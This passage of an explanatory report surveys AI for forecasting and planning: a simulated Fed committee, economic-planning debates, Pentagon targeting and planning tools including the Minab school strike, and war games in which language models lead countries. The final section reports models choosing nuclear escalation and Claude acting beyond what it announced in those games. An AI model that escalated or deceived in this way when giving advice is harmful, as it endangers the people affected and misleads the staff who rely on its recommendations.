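| Same members' views, combined by formula | 0.075 | 0.136 |
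| Assuming no change | 0.126 | 0.370 |
| Taylor rule | 0.396 | 0.350 |

The discussion hardly affected accuracy. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the ECB, writes in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that an earlier version of the paper had reported errors 29% smaller than the formula's, but by July that advantage had disappeared. He also notes that the simulation was much less accurate when the researchers did not reset it to the true interest rate before each meeting. He adds that it covers only the level of the rate, while real committees also decide what to tell the public and whether to buy bonds.

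There is fairly good evidence that the simulation wasn't just repeating decisions from its training data, although the language model could reproduce 97% of them when asked. The average error was similar, at 0.091 points, for the 22 meetings after the training data ended, and the largest errors came at famous meetings whose decisions the model could reproduce correctly. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for a similar system on the meetings of 2023 and 2024, which is 15 correct out of only 16.

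The program's record on live forecasts is short and mixed. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions that the Fed would cut rates that month and raise them in June, but it did neither. After they corrected the program, it forecast a rate of 3.58% for July, which was within the 3.5% to 3.75% range that the Fed kept, as Financial Express' *US Fed holds rates steady as 3 policymakers dissent* reported. The Fed raised rates in September. The paper's projections from March data had put the September rate at only about 3.62% under the new chair, Kevin Warsh, even if the ceasefire with Iran broke down and oil prices jumped.

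The simulation's individual members are less convincing than its totals. In the April simulation, Neel Kashkari and Lisa Cook were among the four members who favoured lower rates. The real Kashkari voted for a rate rise in July, and the real Cook did the same in October, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*. People change their minds when inflation rises, and a profile built from past speeches can easily miss the change.

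This matters because Kazinnik and Sinclair mainly want to use the committee for experiments. In one, the President secretly gets the chair to propose a rate one point lower, and the other members vote it down. If he campaigns for the cut in public, the committee moves about a tenth of the way towards it. In another, four of the twelve seats go either to officials who favour high rates or to officials who favour low ones, and the resulting rates differ by 1.68 points after four meetings. Changing the chair has almost no effect.

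Accurate forecasts of past decisions don't confirm these hypotheses about real committees. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that the simulated response to a new oil shock is about a tenth of what it was in earlier drafts of their paper, which used a simpler version of the program.

Matching the Fed's decisions also doesn't show that those decisions were good. The simulation got the direction of the Fed's decision right at every meeting from 2019 to 2021, a period in which the Fed kept its rate near zero while inflation climbed to 7%. A central bank that used such a simulation for advice would get recommendations that closely reproduced its own habits, including bad ones.

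### Could a computer plan the whole economy?

All these tools set a tax or an interest rate and leave firms and households to decide what to make and buy. Economists have argued for a century about whether a planner could make those decisions too.

Ludwig von Mises started the debate over central planning in 1920 by arguing that if the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no prices. The planner then can't tell whether it is cheaper to build a bridge from steel or from concrete. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in short supply and lowering them for goods left unsold. State-owned firms would treat these prices as given and choose the cheapest way to produce.

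Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the information a planner needs is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. A shipper knows which vessel is half empty today. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Lange thought that computers had settled the matter. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he described the market as an old-fashioned calculating device that a computer could outdo.

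The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already found a way to do such calculations. In 1939, while working on a production problem for a plywood trust, he developed linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources. Suppose a planner has 100 machine hours and 80 tonnes of steel. A tractor takes 2 hours and 1 tonne and is worth 5 points. A pump takes 1 hour and 1 tonne and is worth 3 points. The best plan is 20 tractors and 60 pumps, worth 280 points. The method also shows that one more machine hour would add 2 points and one more tonne of steel would add 1. These "shadow prices" perform many of the functions of the market prices that Mises thought a planner could never have.

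Real economies have millions of products, but making each one directly requires only a few of the others, which makes planning far easier to compute. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers could already do this calculation. Computers are much faster now, so the arithmetic is no longer the strongest objection to economic planning.

Chile began the most famous working system, Project Cybersyn, in 1971 under President Salvador Allende. The British management consultant Stafford Beer designed it. State factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software flagged unusual changes. The factory had some time to fix a problem before the alert went to higher officials. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the telex network helped the government find out where goods were short and which trucks were still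 running. The project ended with the military coup of September 1973. Cybersyn was closer to nowcasting than to planning, since officials used it to monitor current conditions and made the decisions themselves. It also had an economic simulator, but the government never relied on the simulator to make policy, so the project provides little evidence about whether a computer could plan an economy.

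### What faster computers don't solve

The tractor example also shows that computing power can't supply accurate data. Suppose the factory's manager says that a tractor takes 3 machine hours instead of 2, because he wants an easy target. Using that figure, the program finds that the best plan is 10 tractors and 70 pumps. The manager meets it with 10 machine hours to spare, and the country gets half the tractors it could have had.

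Soviet managers hid capacity because a good year usually brought a higher target the next. Sensors could detect some of this hidden capacity, and a planner can reward honesty by letting managers keep part of what they reveal. But the planner then gives up that part, which amounts to bringing back something like profit.

A planner also needs a source for the values of 5 and 3 points. Supporters of planning, such as Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), point out that large firms already predict what customers want and coordinate huge supply chains without an internal market. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can record and use knowledge that was once available only to people on the spot, which would weaken one of Hayek's reasons for leaving decisions to them.

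Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela reply in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that much of the relevant knowledge exists only because people compete and trade, so a planner who abolished the market could not collect it. This seems to be the stronger argument, at least when applied to planning a whole economy. Walmart buys and sells at market prices, and it loses money when it guesses wrong. Its sales data show what people chose from the products on offer at those prices, but are much less informative about products nobody has made yet. AI could still take over much of the planning inside firms and ministries, which can check their plans against outside prices.

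Even a planner who knew everyone's wants would have to decide how much weight to give each person's. In the AI Economist's game, the Saez formula always scored higher than a simplified version of the US federal income tax on the well-being measure, but the US tax often scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity.

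## Planning military operations with AI

Unlike most economic planners, military planners face an opponent who is trying to make their plans fail. AI has made several parts of military planning much faster, but there is far less public evidence that it has made targeting more accurate, and almost none that it helps commanders predict how an enemy will respond.

### How a staff plans an operation

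Suppose a commander has to evacuate 3,000 civilians from a port city that rebels are about to surround. The staff would work roughly like this:

1. They analyse the mission. They establish the deadline, the available ships and aircraft, and anything their orders forbid. They also write down what they have to assume, for example that the rebels have no anti-ship missiles.
2. They develop courses of action, such as evacuating by sea, by air, or by road to a neighbouring country.
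3. They war-game each option by talking it through move by move, with an officer playing the enemy. If ships enter the harbour, the rebels might mine it, so the plan may need minesweepers.
4. They compare the options, and the commander chooses one.
5. They turn the choice into detailed orders for each unit.

War-gaming consists largely of conditional forecasts. With three options, four possible enemy responses to each and four replies to each response, there are 48 sequences, and a staff short of time will play through only a few. A computer could run all 48, but this helps only if they include what the enemy actually does.

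AI tools now have some part in every step of planning a military operation except the commander's choice. Of the two best-known American systems, Maven began with finding targets and Thunderforge with writing plans.

### Maven Smart System

Maven started in 2017 as a project to spot objects in drone video. Palantir, an American software company, has since developed it into a system that covers every step from intelligence to a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think-tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description. In 2024 US Central Command's version took in data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user can then order the strike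 and watch the result on the same screen.

The language model inside Maven, which was Claude when the war with Iran began, can summarise reports, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Accounts differ on how close it comes to choosing targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. A source quoted in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* says that Claude's main task is sifting intelligence reports and that people still direct the targeting. Both could be right, since a summary can strongly influence which targets an analyst considers. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in early 2026 after a dispute with its maker, Anthropic.

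In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, chose the company Scale AI to lead Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes the project as a prototype meant to speed up large-scale planning. Its first users were the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which plan whole campaigns and decide how to divide forces across a region.

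Planners give an AI planning system large volumes of documents and data. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted the system to produce summaries, draft plans and draft orders, and to run automated war games that compare the advantages and risks of each course of action. The developers say their software agents will always work under human oversight. The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* suggests that AI may help most with the mundane task of collecting data for an operation's logistics, which can take hundreds of hours.

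The Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The only public figure for the results comes from the vendor. In an advertisement for an e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI promises to cut planning time by 36% and refers to results from both commands. The figure doesn't show which tasks Scale AI timed or whether the faster plans were as good.

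### The Air Force experiments at Nellis

The US Air Force has published better measurements. In 2025 it ran three experiments, called DASH, through a battle laboratory that belongs to Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas. Companies and a military team built planning tools, and the organisers compared the results with those of human staff. In DASH 1, the Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. The next two produced more detailed figures:

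| | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Build courses of action for air, sea, space and cyber problems |
| AI's time | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Under 1 minute |
| Human time | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes |
| Workable AI options | "On par" with humans; 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
| Workable human options | Not given | 48% |

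The official account of DASH 2, Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is enthusiastic and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that the machines' plans were not all workable and that their errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He attributed such errors partly to the developers having only two weeks to build their tools.

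Subtle errors reduce the time saved, because an expert has to look for them. The AI tools in DASH 2 were 400 times faster per option than the human team. If an officer takes one minute to check each of the ten AI options, and the human options need no extra check, the advantage falls to about fivefold. Two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking the 300 or so solutions to a single problem would take five hours at a minute each. A commander needs a few good options, so the volume is useful only if software can reliably discard the bad ones.

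The 97% figure, which makes the improvement in DASH 3 seem huge, is for the best of several tools. That tool did outperform the people it faced, but the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives no average for the rest. Henley reports that the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

The human score of 48% is also a weak benchmark. Col. John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents and had little time to reread them during the hour-long problem. The company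 behind the winning tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. The experiment fairly tested who copes better with unfamiliar material in a hurry, but it doesn't show that AI plans better than an experienced staff on a familiar problem.

The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand, announcing events such as an airfield closure. DASH 3 was therefore only a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described.

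None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model of planning. If all 13 took equally long, doing one instantly would save less than 8% of the total time. To save 36%, as Scale AI claims, software would have to take over at least 36% of the work. The large speed-ups at Nellis and the much smaller one claimed for Thunderforge are therefore compatible.

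### AI in the war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and about 13,000 in 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with much of this. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he told Congress that Maven had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures must refer to different tasks, so neither measures how much faster the whole process became.

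The number of strikes is an even less reliable measure of what AI contributed. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Adm. Cooper called the opening attack nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq. If he meant the number of targets, US forces could already hit about half as many in a day 14 years before Maven existed. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how long the staff had to prepare the target list.

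Officials have been vague about what the language models did. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, the Pentagon described Maven's general functions but declined to give examples from the war. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, its most specific claim came in a sworn statement, which credited xAI's Grok with helping to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That claim is hard to believe, because CBS News reported in March that Claude was the only large AI system in operation on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon also had an incentive to stress Grok's importance, since it made the statement to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres.

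The war is also a poor substitute for testing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) supports faster adoption but argues that the Pentagon is fielding models faster than it can evaluate them. The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. It missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

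### How accurate is the targeting?

Stanley told Congress that AI can sift data faster and "often more accurately" than an analyst alone, but he gave no figures. But in Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Military Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, and the figures describe it working alone, whereas in practice analysts check its labels.

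An earlier Air Force targeting system shows why confidence scores also need checking. In 2021, it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. An officer relying only on that score would have expected one error in ten targets and got seven or eight. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson said the system had been given the wrong training data.

Accuracy also depends on how well the enemy hides. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. Iran's fixed bases may be such targets, so success there would be weak evidence of how Maven would perform against a well-hidden army.

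Faster targeting can produce more mistakes even when it is no less accurate, because it allows more strikes. If 1% of targets are wrong, a campaign of 1,000 strikes will hit ten wrong places and one of 13,000 will hit 130. To keep the number of mistakes constant, the error rate would have to fall in proportion to the rise in strikes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the November elections. Most of what is public comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside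 the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

They describe an error that long predated the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the compound by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to that database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

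The officials say that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine.

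A United Nations mission gives a somewhat different account. It found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that failing to verify this intelligence was reckless and that there were reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime.

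CBS News could not establish whether Claude had any part in the strike. The public accounts don't explain how much Maven's recommendation influenced the decision, or who looked at the target before approving it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. That is his opinion, and even if he is right, the approval could have been careful or perfunctory.

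Former officials who blame people rather than AI have a good argument, since the faulty entry would have been just as wrong on a paper list. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps. But the software may still have contributed, because it helped cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some users apparently thought it was doing a check that had been left undone.

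The same technology could also prevent such errors. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some. Software is well suited to comparing thousands of old database entries with recent images, which is slow work for people. The Pentagon could run the new functions on the data it held in February to test whether they would have caught the Minab error.

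### Predicting the enemy

Even a plan that is made quickly and hits its targets can fail if the enemy does something unexpected, and supporters hope AI will also help planners anticipate what the enemy will do. In 2025 Adm. Sam Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, said AI could help to detect threats such as a Chinese exercise that conceals preparations for an attack (Defense One, 2025). Vannevar Labs' *Deploying Agentic AI at Talisman Sabre 25* (2025) claims that the company's agents estimated the probabilities of an adversary's actions around a military exercise in Australia and that users could check the predictions against events. It gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the probabilities were any better than an intelligence officer's guess.

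The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the Pentagon looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, but Iran responded within hours. An Army report describes Iran's attacks on American bases as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. US and allied forces intercepted most of the missiles and drones. Iran also hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

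Before the war, the Army moved a command post to Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reported that the Army had forecast that the port's commercial status would deter Iran from attacking it. A drone hit the post on 1 March and killed six soldiers. Soldiers there told CBS News that before the war they had seen US intelligence showing the location on an Iranian target list. If so, the Army already had the information it needed, and processing intelligence faster would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

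An April ceasefire ended the main air campaign but not the fighting. The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) reports that Iran attacked Bahrain three times in less than a week in November. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that in early December Iran was still claiming that tankers had hit mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and that a US blockade had turned back 163 ships. President Trump says that the blockade is working and that the US could end the war quickly. Still, the conflict has lasted nine months, so Iran was far from paralysed before it could respond.

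This shows that a force with the fastest targeting system ever used can still be surprised by its enemy's response. We can't conclude from it that AI forecast the war badly, because the hope of paralysing Iran was an aim rather than a stated probability, and no public account attributes that hope, or the assessment of Port Shuaiba, to AI.

The war in Ukraine offers a similar lesson, though it involved less AI. American intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade in 2022 but expected Ukraine to do much worse than it did. Lt. Gen. Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. Russia made a larger mistake. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think-tank, later found that Russian planners had allowed about ten days for the invasion.

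American, British and Ukrainian officers held eight major tabletop war games to prepare Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, The Washington Post reported that December. They thought Ukrainian forces could, in the best case, reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. After about five months, the forces had advanced about 12 miles. The failure is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how hard it is to predict an opponent's response, even with months to prepare.

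More options don't help much if they all depend on the same wrong assumption. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the enemy behaves as expected, and a plan has a 90% chance of success if they do and 20% if they don't. The plan then succeeds 62% of the time. If software raises the 90% to 97%, the total rises only to about 66%. Suppose the staff also has a second plan that works 70% of the time against the unexpected response. If they could always predict the enemy's response, they could choose between the original plan and the second one and succeed 82% of the time.

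Speed can partly make up for poor foresight, because a staff that replans in minutes can react to surprises instead of predicting them. Ohlund similarly says that generating many courses of action keeps options open as a situation develops. This argument is convincing for rerouting aircraft whose base has been damaged, but much less so for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as starting a war or using up scarce missiles. In September Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needs a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). To do that, planners have to forecast how long the fighting will last, and choosing targets faster doesn't provide that forecast.

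## Language models playing leaders in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they behave in a crisis and how well they predict an opponent. The models nearly always use nuclear weapons in some games and almost never in others. Much of this difference comes from the rules and the wording of the prompts, so the games are a poor guide to what human leaders would do. They are more informative for military staff who ask such models for advice.

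### The first studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models as leaders of invented countries. All five escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst escalation came from a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through human-feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the answers those people prefer.

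*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts responded to a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

### How Payne's game works

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer game in which players could earn a reputation and exploit it. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the players. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

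The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads to its rival's 347, but only 16 army divisions to its rival's 140. Each turn has three phases:

1. Reflection. The model assesses the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own ability to forecast.
2. Forecast. It predicts the opponent's next action and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.
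3. Decision. It announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may be different.

Both sides move at the same time, so each has to predict the other's move. They choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each option has a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only its description. A full-scale conventional assault has a value of 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and a threat to destroy major cities 850.

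Payne also added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chooses an action at the nuclear level, even a warning, the game has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The opponent sees the resulting action but not that it was an accident, although the side that had the accident can reveal this in a public statement. A side that spends ten turns at the nuclear level with a 10% risk each turn has a 65% chance of at least one accident.

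### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The table shows how often each model reached a given level. Each has 14 results, because a game against itself counts twice.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

A tactical strike hits a military target, often on the battlefield, while a strategic one is aimed at the enemy's homeland and cities. Full nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The other two were accidents in which the game raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum, from a final warning in one game and from several tactical strikes in the other.

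The first row probably overstates nuclear use somewhat. Payne counts any action worth 450 or more as tactical use, but the actions worth 850 and 950 are only threats. He mentions three cases in which a country made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Excluding all three would still leave 29 of the 42 results, or 69%. Accidents may account for some of those 29, but Payne doesn't say how many.

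The study's most quoted figure, 95%, refers to two different results, each seen in 20 of the 21 games. In 95% of the games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the first result in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. The only game without tactical use was one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

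Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), both misreport another figure. They state that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper the 25% covers every nuclear-level action, including warnings. For actual use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another, so nuclear strikes deterred opponents even less often than the two summaries suggest.

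Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score was 175 in the open-ended games, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline it was 900, which falls between a threat against cities and a final warning. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended results and in all eight with a deadline.

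GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, while Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2's peak values exaggerate how much it changed on a typical turn, since the average value of its actions rose only from 78 to 200. It escalated mostly late in the game, when it was about to lose.

The deadline's effect is hard to isolate because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. One briefing says that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that success requires nuclear action. Another warns that defeat means the end of the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading either briefing may simply be following it.

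The best evidence that the deadline had a real effect comes from a scenario about mining rights, where survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games, and its output in one of them gave the reason that it was behind and had no later turn to recover. Payne also reports that it held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the deadline was not enforced, but he gives no figures. The deadline probably mattered, but the jump from 175 to 900 does not measure its effect alone.

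### Forecasting the opponent

Payne's game is one of the few tests that score a model's predictions of an enemy's moves turn by turn. The errors below are in points on the 1,000-point ladder.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average bias | 6 too high | 43 too low | 55 too high |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
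| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate in open-ended games, but that is difficult to judge from these figures. The steps on the ladder are about 10 points apart for conventional actions and 100 or more for most nuclear ones. A model that predicted military exercises (40) and faced a full-scale assault (80) would count as within 50 points, even though the assault would have surprised a real army. The paper also has no naive benchmark, such as a forecast that the opponent will repeat its last move. Its text gives the average errors as results for open-ended games, but its table gives the same numbers for all games, so it is unclear how much worse the forecasts were under a deadline.

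Payne describes some very bad forecasts made under deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to total victory over GPT-5.2 on the second-to-last turn. Claude wrote that desperation might override its opponent's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but then forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 chose only to issue a final warning, but an accident escalated it to full nuclear war.

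The models predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay restrained because it had been restrained so far. Economic models failed in much the same way after 2020, when relationships that had held for years broke down. An opponent's past behavior is a useful guide as long as its situation stays similar, but that situation changes when a country is about to lose everything.

Payne concludes that the models could identify a danger but failed to act on it. The format may partly explain this, because the models had to predict one action instead of giving a probability for each. If a model put the chance of a conventional attack at 60% and of a nuclear attack at 40%, its correct answer would be "conventional attack". A planner would need both probabilities, because ignoring a 40% chance of a nuclear attack would be reckless. But the format doesn't explain every failure. Near the end of one game, Gemini wrote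 that its opponent was bluffing and that it would call the bluff, so it was apparently acting on its forecast.

The models could also have learned more from one another's deceptions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once the conflict was nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents failed to adapt, even though they could see its recent announcements and actions side by side.

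### What the rules reward

The rules of Payne's game favour escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ends the game. If one side launches a conventional assault and the other a limited nuclear strike, the nuclear side gains territory. Both sides lose troops and weapons in nuclear combat, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. The models received the result of each turn but not the numbers behind it, so they could still learn that the more violent side usually came out ahead.

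Another rule gives players a reason to use a nuclear weapon early. A threat against cities counts as 350 points until someone has carried out a nuclear strike, and as the full 850 afterwards. Payne included the rule so that threats would carry weight only after someone had shown a willingness to act.

The models refused even the smallest concession, and their briefings are a likelier cause than the scoring, since that concession was worth only five points less than returning to the starting positions. In one briefing, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that it would set off challenges around the world. A human player with the same instructions might well refuse to concede too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

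Users can also push a model towards restraint. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two changes that need little expertise in a 14-day war game, and reported promising early results in controlling escalation. But it tested only one small model without safety training, so these changes may work differently on the models that armed forces use.

### The same model in other tests

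Two studies published in August 2026 tested GPT-5.2, which was also in Payne's game, and some models newer than the other two in that game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models each make a single move at the end of a fixed crisis. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to "WIN", that a nuclear launch would win immediately and that the enemy couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when it was already winning comfortably. With the English prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly but never when it was level or ahead.

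For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

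GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Leads a country, with up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a country, with 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Told to win, and the enemy can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |

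Part of the gap arises because a long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 2% chance of using one on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. This could explain the open-ended result, but not the results with deadlines or Touchent's. A figure for how often a model uses nuclear weapons therefore means little without a description of the test.

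An instruction that seems harmless can change a model's decision. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs. When it was also told to write out its whole analysis in English, it launched in 93%. When the prompt stayed in English but the analysis had to be in Japanese, it launched in 37%. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese texts link nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, which is plausible but untested, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

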